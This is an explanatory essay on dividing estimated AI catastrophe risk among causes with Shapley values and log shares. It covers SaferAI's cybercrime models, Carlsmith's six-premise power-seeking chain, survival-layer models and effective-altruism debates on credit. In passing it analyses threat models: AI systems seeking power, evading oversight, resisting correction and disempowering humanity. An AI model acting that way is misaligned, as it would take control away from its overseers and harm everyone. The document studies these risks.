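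SaferAI warns that its estimates "should not be used directly for decision-making without further validation", but the researchers think the results can help people compare risks and decide which to address first. Using them this way seems reasonable for large differences between factors that the human experts estimated. It is harder to defend for comparisons between a probability and a quantity in the other eight models, because the simulated experts seem to have treated the two differently.

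### Negative shares and zero baselines

The researchers turn the log contributions into percentages by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values. If attempts double and the success rate halves, the reported shares are +50 and −50 percent, although the damage hasn't changed. A rise of 1 percent that another factor exactly cancels would give the same shares.

Using absolute values keeps every share between −100 and +100 percent. Dividing by the net change would be impossible when the changes cancel, and would give absurd figures when they almost cancel. For example, if attempts double and the success rate falls to 51 percent of its old value, the damage rises by 2 percent, and the shares of that rise would be about 3,500 and −3,400 percent.

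The drawback is that the signed shares no longer add up to 100 percent. If attempts double, success rises fourfold and damage per attack halves, the shares are 25, 50 and −25 percent, which add up to 50. If all the factors fall, the shares add up to −100. The shares also don't show the size of the change. In the first two rows of the earlier table, almost the same percentages describe a 6 percent rise in risk and an eightfold rise. Anyone who compares the shares of different models therefore also needs the change in total risk, which SaferAI reports separately for each model.

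Logarithms also fail when the baseline risk is zero, because no multiplier can raise a factor from zero to a positive number. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that a type of attack nobody attempts today is hard to model, since the numbers of attackers and attempts both start at zero.

Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't solve this, because the shares then depend on the number the analyst picks. Suppose that AI raises the number of attackers to 10 and the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. If there was one attacker before, the number of attackers gets a log share of 62 percent. If the expected number was 0.01, the share is 83 percent, and if it was 0.0001, the share is 89 percent. The ordinary Shapley share is 58 percent with a baseline of one attacker and between 62 and 63 percent with a baseline of 0.01, 0.0001 or zero.

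A zero baseline is hard to avoid for AI catastrophe. A world without AI has no misaligned AI systems, so a model that multiplies the number of such systems by the harm each one does would start from zero. An analyst could instead use an earlier year as the baseline, but the shares would then describe the growth in risk since that year, not the whole risk.

### Factors that move together

Each factor has its own multiplier only if the factors don't affect one another. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that they are independent, arguing that attackers would make many more attempts if attacks became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more on protection if they were losing too much money. SaferAI agreed that its models assume independence, but replied that modelling the connections would require experts to estimate still more numbers, and that poor estimates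 might do more harm than good.

The connections can change what a share means. Suppose that attempts double only because attacks have become four times as likely to succeed. Attempts still get a log share of 33 percent, but keeping the success rate at its old level would prevent the entire increase. In the same exchange, SaferAI says that one purpose of the shares is to help choose protective measures, and that choice depends heavily on whether lowering the success rate would also reduce attempts.

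### When researchers can replay the event

Other researchers have used the Shapley value to explain failures in simulated systems of AI agents, which are programs that take actions on their own. They can calculate v(S) by rerunning the simulation with some of the actions changed.

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated economy, a financial market and a social network, each with 10 or 20 agents. They ran each system with five different language models and waited for an extreme event, such as a burst of volatility in the market. To divide the responsibility, they treated every action by every agent as a separate cause. They removed an action by replacing it with one that experts considered safe and letting the rest of the simulation respond. A typical run of the economy involved more than 300 actions, so they averaged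 each action's contribution across 1,000 random orders.

They concluded that a small group of agents usually drives an extreme event. Their evidence was that the Gini index, which they used to measure concentration, was often above 0.4. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the index would be exactly 0.4 if six out of ten agents contributed equally and the other four contributed nothing.

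Their test of the method is more convincing. They replaced the actions with the highest Shapley values, ran the simulation again and measured the change in risk. In the market with GPT-4o mini agents, replacing the top ten actions lowered the risk by 60 percent, while replacing ten random ones lowered it by about 1 percent. But in the economy with Qwen-Plus agents, replacing the top three raised the risk by 32 percent. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over different combinations of the other actions, so replacing actions with high values doesn't guarantee a reduction when the others stay as they were.

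In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studies a more ordinary kind of failure, in which an automated agent loses money while handling problem payments. The agents follow fixed rules and receive messages that may arrive late, twice or not at all. Because the simulation is deterministic, Sharma can restore one message, rerun the case and measure exactly how much of the loss disappears.

In one case, a dropped message and a badly ordered one together cost a merchant $28, though neither would have done any damage alone. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each, but repairing either one saves the full $28. Sharma calls such figures "signed allocations" and avoids the word "share", because some faults reduce the loss. For example, an agent that ships goods at the first sign of payment did better on balance when messages went missing.

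Sharma also planted known causes in 545 cases. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed to the agent every failure that the messages had caused, a total of $114,383.40 in losses. The Shapley method identified the right cause every time, but so did a search for the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss. In a further comparison, this search needed an average of 2.3 reruns per case, against 280.1 for the Shapley method. Someone who only wants to fix the problem therefore has little reason to compute the full division. These results come from agents with fixed rules, and Sharma leaves open how well the methods would work for language models, which can act differently each time.

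If a list of causes omits one, the others receive its part of the risk, as when the agent is blamed for lost messages. In the three-cause example, an analyst might take the race for granted and list only misalignment and misuse. The Shapley values of these two causes would then be 7 and 5 points instead of 5 and 3.5. The total would still be 12, so a reader could not tell from the table that racing was missing.

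The baseline must be chosen as carefully in a simulation as anywhere else. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) propose a baseline for assigning responsibility. To calculate v(S), they keep the actual behaviour of the agents in S and assume that all the others do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. The paper contains definitions and proofs but no experiments.

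They illustrate it with two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and fail to brake, so they are certain to crash. If the first car had braked, it would still have had a 20 percent chance of failing to stop, and the second car would have had a 60 percent chance. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, which neither car could have avoided. The Shapley value divides the other 88 percentage points into 64 for the first car and 24 for the second. The first car gets more because it had the better chance of stopping, which makes sense for responsibility even though both cars did the same thing.

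Nobody can replay a global catastrophe in this way, because no simulator is known to respond as the world would. SaferAI can at least recalculate its formula for any combination of factors. When it published the post, it planned to compare the results with real cyber incidents but had not yet done so. A model of human extinction could be just as easy to recalculate, but there would be no incidents to compare it with.

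## Sharing a risk estimate built from a chain of premises

Forecasters often split the route to an AI catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. There is no standard method, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and some people give only an overall figure, as did an Anthropic researcher quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Unlike an overall figure, a chain of premises has separate parts, so the risk appears to be already divided among them.

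The best-known chain is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) and gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

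1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65 percent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80 percent.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total: 65 percent.
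5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future: 95 percent.

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. It is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Low and high guesses for the premises gave products from about 1 to 40 percent, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The original six probabilities are out of date as a forecast, but they are still good for testing methods of dividing a risk.

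### One sixth each

If we treat the premises as causes and "remove" one by setting its probability to zero, the estimated risk falls to zero. This holds for every premise, so each has an attributable fraction of 100 percent, and the six fractions add up to 600 percent.

The Shapley value then gives every premise the same share. For n premises and a total risk of r, the proof takes two lines:

- v(N) = r and v(S) = 0 for every smaller set S, so the first premise to go lowers the risk by r and the others lower it by 0.
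- Each premise goes first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is r/n.

Here each premise gets 0.86 percentage points, or one sixth of the risk. This division doesn't depend on the individual probabilities, so the premise at 95 percent gets as much as each of the two at 40 percent. If we added the premise that AI systems will run on computers, with a probability of 100 percent, the risk would still be 5.1 percent, but each of the seven premises, including the new one, would get one seventh of it.

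Equal shares reflect the fact that breaking the chain at any link prevents the catastrophe. But they depend only on the number of premises, not on their probabilities.

### Dividing the safety

We could instead remove the doubt about a premise by setting its probability to 100 percent. Doing this for all six premises would raise the risk estimate to 100 percent, an increase of 94.9 percentage points, which the Shapley value can divide among the premises.

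Premise 3's contribution depends heavily on the order. If we make it certain first, the risk rises by 7.7 points, from 5.1 to 12.8 percent. If we make it certain last, the risk rises by 60 points, from 40 to 100 percent. The average over all 720 orders is 28.0 points, or 29.5 percent of the total.

| Premise | Probability | Share of risk (set to 0) | Share of shortfall (set to 100%) | Log share | Fall in risk after a 10-point cut |
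|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 16.7% | 29.5% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| 5. Loses all power | 40% | 16.7% | 29.5% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 16.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 10.5% |

The log shares come from dividing the logarithm of the probability, as SaferAI did with its cybercrime models. Here, they are close to the shares of the shortfall.

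These shares depend on the probabilities, but they divide the safety rather than the risk, where safety is the 94.9-point probability that at least one premise fails. Premise 3 has a large share because it is doubtful, and that doubt is much of why the estimate is as low as 5 percent. A reader who saw "alignment: 29.5 percent" in a table of AI risks would probably conclude that the difficulty of alignment causes 29.5 percent of the danger, which is close to the opposite of what the figure means.

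Anyone who now considers premise 1 settled can raise its probability from 65 to 100 percent. The risk then rises to 7.9 percent, and the premise's share of the shortfall drops to zero, while its share of the risk remains one sixth.

The last column of the table shows the effect of lowering each probability by 10 percentage points. Premises 3 and 5 again have the largest effect, because 10 points is a quarter of their value. But if we lower a probability by a tenth of its value, the risk falls by a tenth whichever premise we choose. The ranking therefore depends on whether a change from 40 to 30 percent is as easy to bring about as one from 95 to 85, which we can't determine from a formula.

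### Why premises are not causes

A risk function for six causes has 64 values, one for each subset of the causes. Carlsmith gives only six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises. The probability that APS systems do great damage has no obvious meaning in a world where nobody can build them. Setting premise 1 to zero makes the product zero but doesn't describe such a world in any detail.

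Making one premise certain could also change the probabilities of the others. The 65 percent for premise 4 allows for the possibility that people will see early failures and respond to them. If everyone knew that safe APS systems were much harder to build, they might respond more carefully, which would lower the figure for premise 4. The calculation of the shortfall keeps it at 65 percent.

Real causes often affect several premises at once. In Carlsmith's discussion, competition makes risky systems more attractive to deploy (premise 3), pushes developers to follow less responsible rivals (premise 4) and handicaps cautious developers who are trying to correct the damage (premise 5). Suppose that ending the competition would lower these three probabilities from 40, 65 and 40 percent to 30, 50 and 30. The risk would fall from 5.1 to 2.2 percent, but the table has no row for competition. The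 table can also leave out a background assumption. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this kind of case for AI risk rests on a strong version of the claim that agents with many different goals will all find power useful, and that the leading defences of that claim fall short. A reader persuaded by the paper would probably have to lower more than one of the six probabilities.

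Premise 6 is largely a moral judgement about a world in which AI systems have already taken power, not a cause. If everyone rejected it, the estimate would fall to zero without any change in what happened to people. The equal division nevertheless assigns it one sixth of the risk.

The number of premises is also the author's choice. An appendix to Carlsmith's report compresses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. The first premise and its probability are the same as before, but its share under an equal split doubles from one sixth to one third. Its share of the shortfall changes little, from 15.3 to 16.4 percent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, and one of its preconditions is that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training.

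Splitting a premise has a similar effect. If we split premise 3 into two steps of 63.2 percent each, their product is still 40 percent, but under the equal division the pair gets two sevenths of the risk instead of one sixth. Its share of the shortfall rises only from 29.5 to 31.5 percent, and its log share does not change. Logarithms are therefore the safest choice for comparing the doubt about different premises, though they don't measure what each premise contributes to the danger.

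### The trouble with many stages

Premise chains are still in use, and so are the objections to them. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplies five probabilities:

- People build superintelligent AI: 90 percent.
- Roughly the current training methods fail to align it: 30 percent.
- Further work on alignment fails too: 30 percent.
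- No alarming incident leads to a ban: 40 percent, the figure that the total requires, although the review describes the odds of being saved this way as about a coin flip.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80 percent.

The product is 2.6 percent, far below the book's near-certainty. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms replies that the review commits what Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith had already listed the main ways that multiplying premises can mislead. When judging a later premise, forecasters may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the product. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false.

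Harms applies the same method to survival to show how it can mislead. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity must survive it in the first year, then in the second, and so on. Someone who hesitated to put the chance of surviving any one year above 98 percent would estimate a 13 percent chance of surviving all hundred. A long chain of premises makes its conclusion look unlikely, whether that conclusion is doom or survival.

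A single stage can itself be a chain of premises. Harms argues that an alarming incident would save humanity only if an AI did something frightening and people noticed, joined forces against it, won, and banned the technology more or less permanently. At 80 percent each, the chance of all five is 33 percent. Putting that figure into the review's chain would raise the total from 2.6 to 4.4 percent. One commenter objected that the argument for doom is mostly a conjunction, so the argument for survival must be mostly a disjunction, in which any one of several things is enough. The logic is correct, but it doesn't establish how likely each way out is, which is what Harms disputes.

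Suppose a forecaster considers two theories of AI equally likely. On the optimistic one, each of five stages has a 50 percent chance of going badly, and on the pessimistic one, each has a 90 percent chance. The chance that all five go badly is the average of 0.5⁵ and 0.9⁵, which is 31 percent. A forecaster who fails to update would give every stage the average chance of 70 percent, and multiplying five of these gives only 17 percent. Each stage that goes badly makes the pessimistic theory more likely, so the chance should rise from 70 percent for the first stage to 76 for the second, 81 for the third, 84 for the fourth and 87 for the fifth.

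In the correct chain, the five stages are alike in every way, but the first has a log share of 31 percent and the last has 12 percent, only because the forecaster listed them in that order. Averaging over orders of removal does not fix this, because the probabilities already depend on the listing order.

### Four chances of survival

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of safety that could save humanity. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, humanity could still be saved by *alignment*, where the AI's goals don't lead it to destroy us, or by *oversight*, where people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the risk is the product of their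 probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

If every layer has an even chance of working, the risk is 6.25 percent. An optimist who gives each layer 90 percent gets 0.01 percent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 percent gets 66 percent. These risks differ by a factor of 6,561, which the paper mistakenly applies to the chance of survival, where the factor is about three. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving us would need at least 75 percent confidence in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5 percent. The paper's estimate isn't comparable with Carlsmith's, because it covers a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070 and excludes cases in which AI systems rule but leave people considerable freedom in their own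 lives.

A reply by another philosopher, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), welcomes the reversal of the usual starting point. The reversal changes which baseline seems natural, though it doesn't change a consistent set of probabilities. An analyst who starts from survival will tend to ask what happens if a premise is false, which leads to equal shares of the risk. If the analyst starts from destruction, the question will be what happens if a layer of safety is missing. That is the same as setting a premise to 100 percent, so the analyst will divide the safety rather than the risk.

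Even then, the four probabilities do not determine how to divide the credit for survival among the layers. One of the paper's imagined forecasters, an "alignment fan", gives the layers 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent chances of working, for a 78.4 percent chance of survival. We can credit each layer only with the cases it saves after the earlier layers have failed, or we can average its contribution over all orders of the layers, as the Shapley value does.

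| Layer | Chance of working if earlier layers fail | Points of survival, in the listed order | Points of survival, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 18.0 | 11.8 |
| Alignment | 50% | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| Oversight | 40% | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Sum | | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Averaging gives oversight almost twice as much, because it also credits oversight for cases in which it would have worked but another layer saved humanity first. Cappelen and colleagues compare such cases to a castaway for whom two companies each send a boat. In a narrow sense, the castaway survives thanks to the company whose boat they board, and in a broader sense, thanks to both. The paper rightly says that choosing between these senses doesn't affect the overall probability of survival, but the choice does affect the shares.

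The averaged column also depends on an assumption the forecaster never made, that oversight has a 40 percent chance of working whether or not alignment succeeds. The 40 percent applies only when alignment has failed, and nobody has estimated the chance when alignment succeeds.

Success in one layer can make another less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of these evades the technology and destroys humanity. In the alignment fan's figures, raising the chance that oversight succeeds from 40 to 50 percent lowers the risk from 21.6 to 18 percent, but if the same improvement removed any chance of a ban, the risk would rise to 22.5 percent.

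### More than one route

All these chains assume a single route to catastrophe. With a second route, making one premise false no longer eliminates the risk, and the equal shares disappear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula with two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. After a takeover, humanity escapes doom only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. p₃ is the probability that the AI is not well aligned, and p₄ is the probability that it is not corrigible if it is well aligned.

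Suppose p₁ is 80 percent and the other three are 50 percent each. The first route carries a risk of 20 percent and the second 10 percent, for a total of 30 percent. Setting p₁ or p₂ to zero still removes all the risk. Setting p₃ to zero removes only 10 points, because some cases that would have ended in the first kind of disaster now end in the second, raising the second route's risk from 10 to 20 percent. Setting p₄ to zero also removes 10 points. The Shapley shares of the total risk are 36 percent each for p₁ and p₂, and 14 percent each for p₃ and p₄. Premises that both routes need get larger shares, which is sensible, but the shares now depend on how many routes the author thought to include.

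Much of the risk may come from other routes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* models many scenarios, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) exists by 2070. It puts the risk from losing control of such a system at about 6 percent and the risk from all AI-related catastrophes at about 12 percent. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent likewise covers only misaligned AI, and the same review puts the risk of people using AI in other ways to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8 percent.

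*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that multiplying general factors such as capability, autonomy and access would hide important differences between mechanisms. It instead adds existential outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe to those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. An analyst dividing the risk among causes would do better to start from such a sum, because at least some of its terms describe different events.

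### Doubt about the estimate

A premise chain is more useful for locating a disagreement. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate probabilities for the same six premises. Carlsmith's post *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median estimates.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
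|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Loses all power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

When asked for the overall probability, the superforecasters gave 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the premises. Their medians still show where they disagreed with Carlsmith, since they were more worried than he was about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Combining their first three figures with Carlsmith's last three gives 10 percent, twice his own estimate.

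Logarithms can divide the gap between Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1 percent and the superforecasters' 0.2 percent among the premises. Premise 5 accounts for 65 percent of the gap, premise 4 for 30 percent and premise 6 for 27 percent. The first three premises together account for minus 22 percent, because they narrow the gap. The baseline is another group's actual estimate, so this method doesn't require imagining a world without a premise. But it divides a disagreement rather than the risk itself, so premise 5 would have no share if both sides had given it 40 percent. Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" toward the superforecasters, partly because the question behind premise 6 is more philosophical than empirical.

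One person's uncertainty can be divided in a similar way. A forecaster who gives a premise a 40 percent probability is unsure whether it is true, but can also be unsure of the 40 percent, in the sense that more evidence might change it. Suppose a forecaster is sure of four of Carlsmith's probabilities, but thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 35 or 45 percent for premise 3, and equally likely to be 10 or 70 percent for premise 5. Both still average 40 percent, and if the two doubts are unrelated, the overall estimate is still 5.1 percent.

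The two premises therefore have equal shares of both the risk and the shortfall. But uncertainty about premise 3 moves the estimate only between 4.5 and 5.8 percent, while uncertainty about premise 5 moves it between 1.3 and 9.0 percent. The Shapley value assigns 97 percent of the estimate's variance to premise 5 and 3 percent to premise 3, so a forecaster deciding what to study next should start with premise 5. If that research confirmed the 40 percent figure, the estimated risk would stay the same and all the remaining uncertainty would come from premise 3.

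## Risk shares and the effect of an intervention

A foundation that wants to lower a risk needs to know how much its money would reduce it. Shapley shares don't measure this, because they are calculated by removing each cause completely, which no grant will do. In the three-cause example, misalignment may therefore not be the best place to spend, even though its share is 42 percent, against 29 percent each for misuse and racing.

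### Causes that are partly present

Suppose each cause can be present to any degree between 0 and 1, where 1 is its present level and 0 is its baseline. Call the degrees m, u and r. If each joint term shrinks in proportion to every cause it needs, the risk in percentage points is:

risk = 2m + u + 2mr + ur + 6mur

With all three degrees at 1, this gives the usual 12 points. The *marginal effect* of a cause is the change in risk per unit of change in its degree, while the other causes stay where they are. Today the marginal effects are:

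- misalignment: 2 + 2r + 6ur = 10 points
- misuse: 1 + r + 6mr = 8 points
- racing: 2m + u + 6mu = 9 points

These equal the first-removal effects because the risk is linear in each degree when the others are held fixed. Cutting misalignment by 1 percent therefore lowers the risk by 0.1 points.

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced functions of this kind, five years before proposing the Owen value. Owen's theorem connects them to the Shapley value, which is the average of a cause's marginal effect as all the causes rise together from 0 to 1:

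φ(i) = ∫₀¹ (marginal effect of i when every cause is at degree t) dt

The marginal effect of misalignment at degree t is 2 + 2t + 6t², which integrates to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points. The marginal effect is 1 + t + 6t² for misuse and 3t + 6t² for racing, and each integrates to 3.5 points.

The degree t can also be read as a probability. As *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the marginal effect at t is what a cause adds on average if each of the other causes is independently present with probability t. If t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every number of other causes is equally likely to be present, as when causes are removed in a random order.

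Our world is at t = 1, the end of this path. At about t = 0.56, the marginal effects are 5.0, 3.4 and 3.6 points, close to the Shapley values. At that point there is a little more than half as much misalignment, misuse and racing as in our world, and the total risk is 3.7 percent. In our world, each Shapley value is at most half of the corresponding marginal effect.

### What the same money buys

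Marginal effects still leave out how hard each cause is to change. Suppose a foundation could use a single grant to cut misalignment by 2 percent, misuse by 10 percent, or racing by 5 percent.

| Target | Shapley share | Marginal effect | Cut | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 41.7% | 10 points | 2% | 0.20 points |
| Misuse | 29.2% | 8 points | 10% | 0.80 points |
| Racing | 29.2% | 9 points | 5% | 0.45 points |

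Misalignment has the largest share of the risk and the largest marginal effect, but working on it is the worst use of this grant. The grant would have to cut misalignment by 8 percent instead of 2 to do as much good as the work on misuse.

Multiplying each Shapley value by the size of the cut underestimates how much the grant would lower the risk, and it can rank the causes wrongly. It gives 0.10 points for misalignment, 0.35 for misuse and 0.18 for racing. This ranking is right, but each figure is at most half the actual reduction. If the grant could instead cut racing by 9.5 percent, that would lower the risk by 0.86 points, more than the 0.80 from cutting misuse, but the multiplication would still give misuse the larger figure, 0.35 points compared with 0.33 for racing.

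Dividing money among causes in proportion to their Shapley shares can lower the risk less than spending it all on one cause. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI experts, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Suppose the foundation has five times as much money, and each further cut costs the same as the first. If it spends everything on misuse, it halves misuse and lowers the risk by 4 points. If it divides the money in proportion to the Shapley shares, it lowers the risk by only 2.1 points.

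The eight values of the original risk function don't determine the best use of the grant either, because they don't show how the risk changes between a cause's baseline and its present level. Suppose the harm from racing grows with the square of its intensity. The eight values stay the same, and so do the Shapley shares. But racing's marginal effect doubles to 18 points, and cutting racing by 5 percent now lowers the risk by 0.88 points, which makes it the best use of the grant. An analyst has to estimate the effect of the specific cut that the grant would fund.

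### Choosing projects together

How much one project reduces risk depends on which others go ahead. If misuse falls by half, racing's marginal effect drops from 9 points to 5.5, because many of the catastrophes that required both misuse and racing can no longer happen. Misalignment's marginal effect drops from 10 points to 7, but its Shapley share rises from 42 to 50 percent, since it now accounts for 4 of the 8 points of total risk.

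| Programme | Risk that remains | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halve misuse | 8% | 4 points |
| Halve racing | 7.5% | 4.5 points |
| Halve both | 5.25% | 6.75 points |

Two foundations that evaluated their programmes separately would expect to remove 8.5 points between them, 1.75 more than they would. It is better to calculate the remaining risk under each complete plan and choose the plan with the lowest. This overlap favours putting all the money into one cause, as long as further cuts cost no more than the first. In practice the first cuts are usually the cheapest, which favours spreading the money.

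Marginal effects can also be too low when causes are substitutes. Each of the two companies that plan to publish the same dangerous model has a marginal effect of zero, so a foundation that considered one company at a time would do nothing. Their Shapley values of 2.5 points each show that the companies matter, but they don't mean that stopping one would achieve half as much as stopping both. The foundation needs to compare whole plans, such as stopping one company or stopping both, to get the right answer.

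### Parfit's rescue missions

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people who do good together. Derek Parfit discussed it in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. The first mistake is the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each member of a group produces an equal share of what the group achieves. Parfit used two rescue missions to show that people who follow this view will sometimes let others die needlessly.

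In the first, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform whose weight raises a lift. Three are already going. A fourth rescuer could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth person would take the fourth place on the platform. On the share-of-the-total view, joining is better because it counts as saving 25 lives rather than 10. But 110 people live if the rescuer goes elsewhere, compared with 100 if the rescuer joins.

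In the second mission, all four rescuers must take part or the hundred people will die, but one of the four could instead save fifty others alone. On this view, that rescuer should leave because a share of 25 lives is less than 50, even though only 50 people would then live instead of 100.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, concludes that the totals are what matter and that dividing them by the size of the group gives no moral insight. Unlike an equal split, the Shapley value gives nothing to people who never make a difference, but it fails in the same two cases. In the second mission, each of the four rescuers has a Shapley value of 25 lives. In the first, five people could stand on the platform and any four are enough, so each has a Shapley value of 20. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, gets the same figure by dividing the hundred lives by five. Because 20 is still more than 10, a rescuer who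 compared those figures would still make the wrong choice.

### The case for sharing credit

Nuño Sempere revived the question for effective altruists, who try to find where money and work will do the most good. They usually measure a donation by its *counterfactual* impact, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. In *Shapley values* (2019), he argues that donors who each maximise counterfactual impact can do less good together than they could have.

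In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and produces 10 units. If they fund the large project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, since the project needed both contributions. If they fund the two small projects, each can claim only 10, although the total is 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for the small ones, so choosing the option with the higher Shapley value leads them to the better plan.

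Counterfactual impact can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a counterfactual difference, but someone deserves credit for calculus. Sempere also gives a version of the two-company case in which ten people each release a copy of the language model GPT-2, and the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment that the Shapley value works best when people are making a decision together. If Bob has already paid $1,000 toward the large project, Alice's $1,000 will produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere. If she simply compared Shapley values, 7.5 against 10, she would choose the worse project. Ord suggested treating partners who are committed to a known choice as part of the environment, and using the Shapley value only for people whose decisions are still "live".

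David Manheim accepts this principle but thinks it rarely excuses large donors. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, he discusses the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has tried to estimate whether its spending on malaria leads the Global Fund, a large international health funder, to spend less. This treats the Global Fund almost as an opponent, although both want fewer people to die of malaria. Manheim argues that funders make such decisions repeatedly and adjust to one another, so even a funder that seems to decide last is partway through a longer series of decisions.

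The effect of an intervention depends on what others will do, as Manheim's example of three vaccine programmes shows. Each programme has an independent 50 percent chance of success. If two are certain to go ahead, the third adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of getting a vaccine. Three such contributions total 37.5 points, but the chance that at least one programme succeeds is 87.5 percent. If success is worth five times the cost of a programme, three funders who each expected the other two programmes to go ahead would all refuse to pay, and there would be no vaccine. One commenter pointed out that 12.5 points would then be the wrong figure, because the other programmes would no longer be certain to go ahead. A first programme adds 50 points, a second 25 and a third 12.5.

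Better forecasts of what others will do solve much of Sempere's problem too. In *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog imagines four people who could each save 50 lives alone or join a mission that needs all four and saves 100 in total. If one person's refusal would lead the others to refuse, it would raise the total from 100 to 200, so refusing is better on a correct counterfactual comparison. Joining is better on that comparison only if the other three will join regardless, and it is then the right choice because it saves 100 lives instead of 50.

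This comparison can't get four people out of a bad plan when each correctly expects the others to stay. Chappell gives the example of two surgeons who lose each other at a station. They will save ten lives if both take the first train, two if both take the second, and none if they separate. If both choose the second train, neither could have done better by choosing differently alone, but together they could have saved eight more people. Parfit concluded in 1984 that we must consider what groups of people do together, then withdrew the claim in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*. Whether or not Parfit's 1984 claim is right, the surgeons need to talk to each other and compare ten lives with two, and dividing the lives between them wouldn't help.

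### Importance, neglectedness and the number of players

Vasco Grilo, replying to comments on Manheim's post, worked out the Shapley value for a common kind of problem. Suppose N people could each work on a problem worth V, and each has an independent probability p of solving it. Before subtracting costs, each person's Shapley value is:

V × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ÷ N

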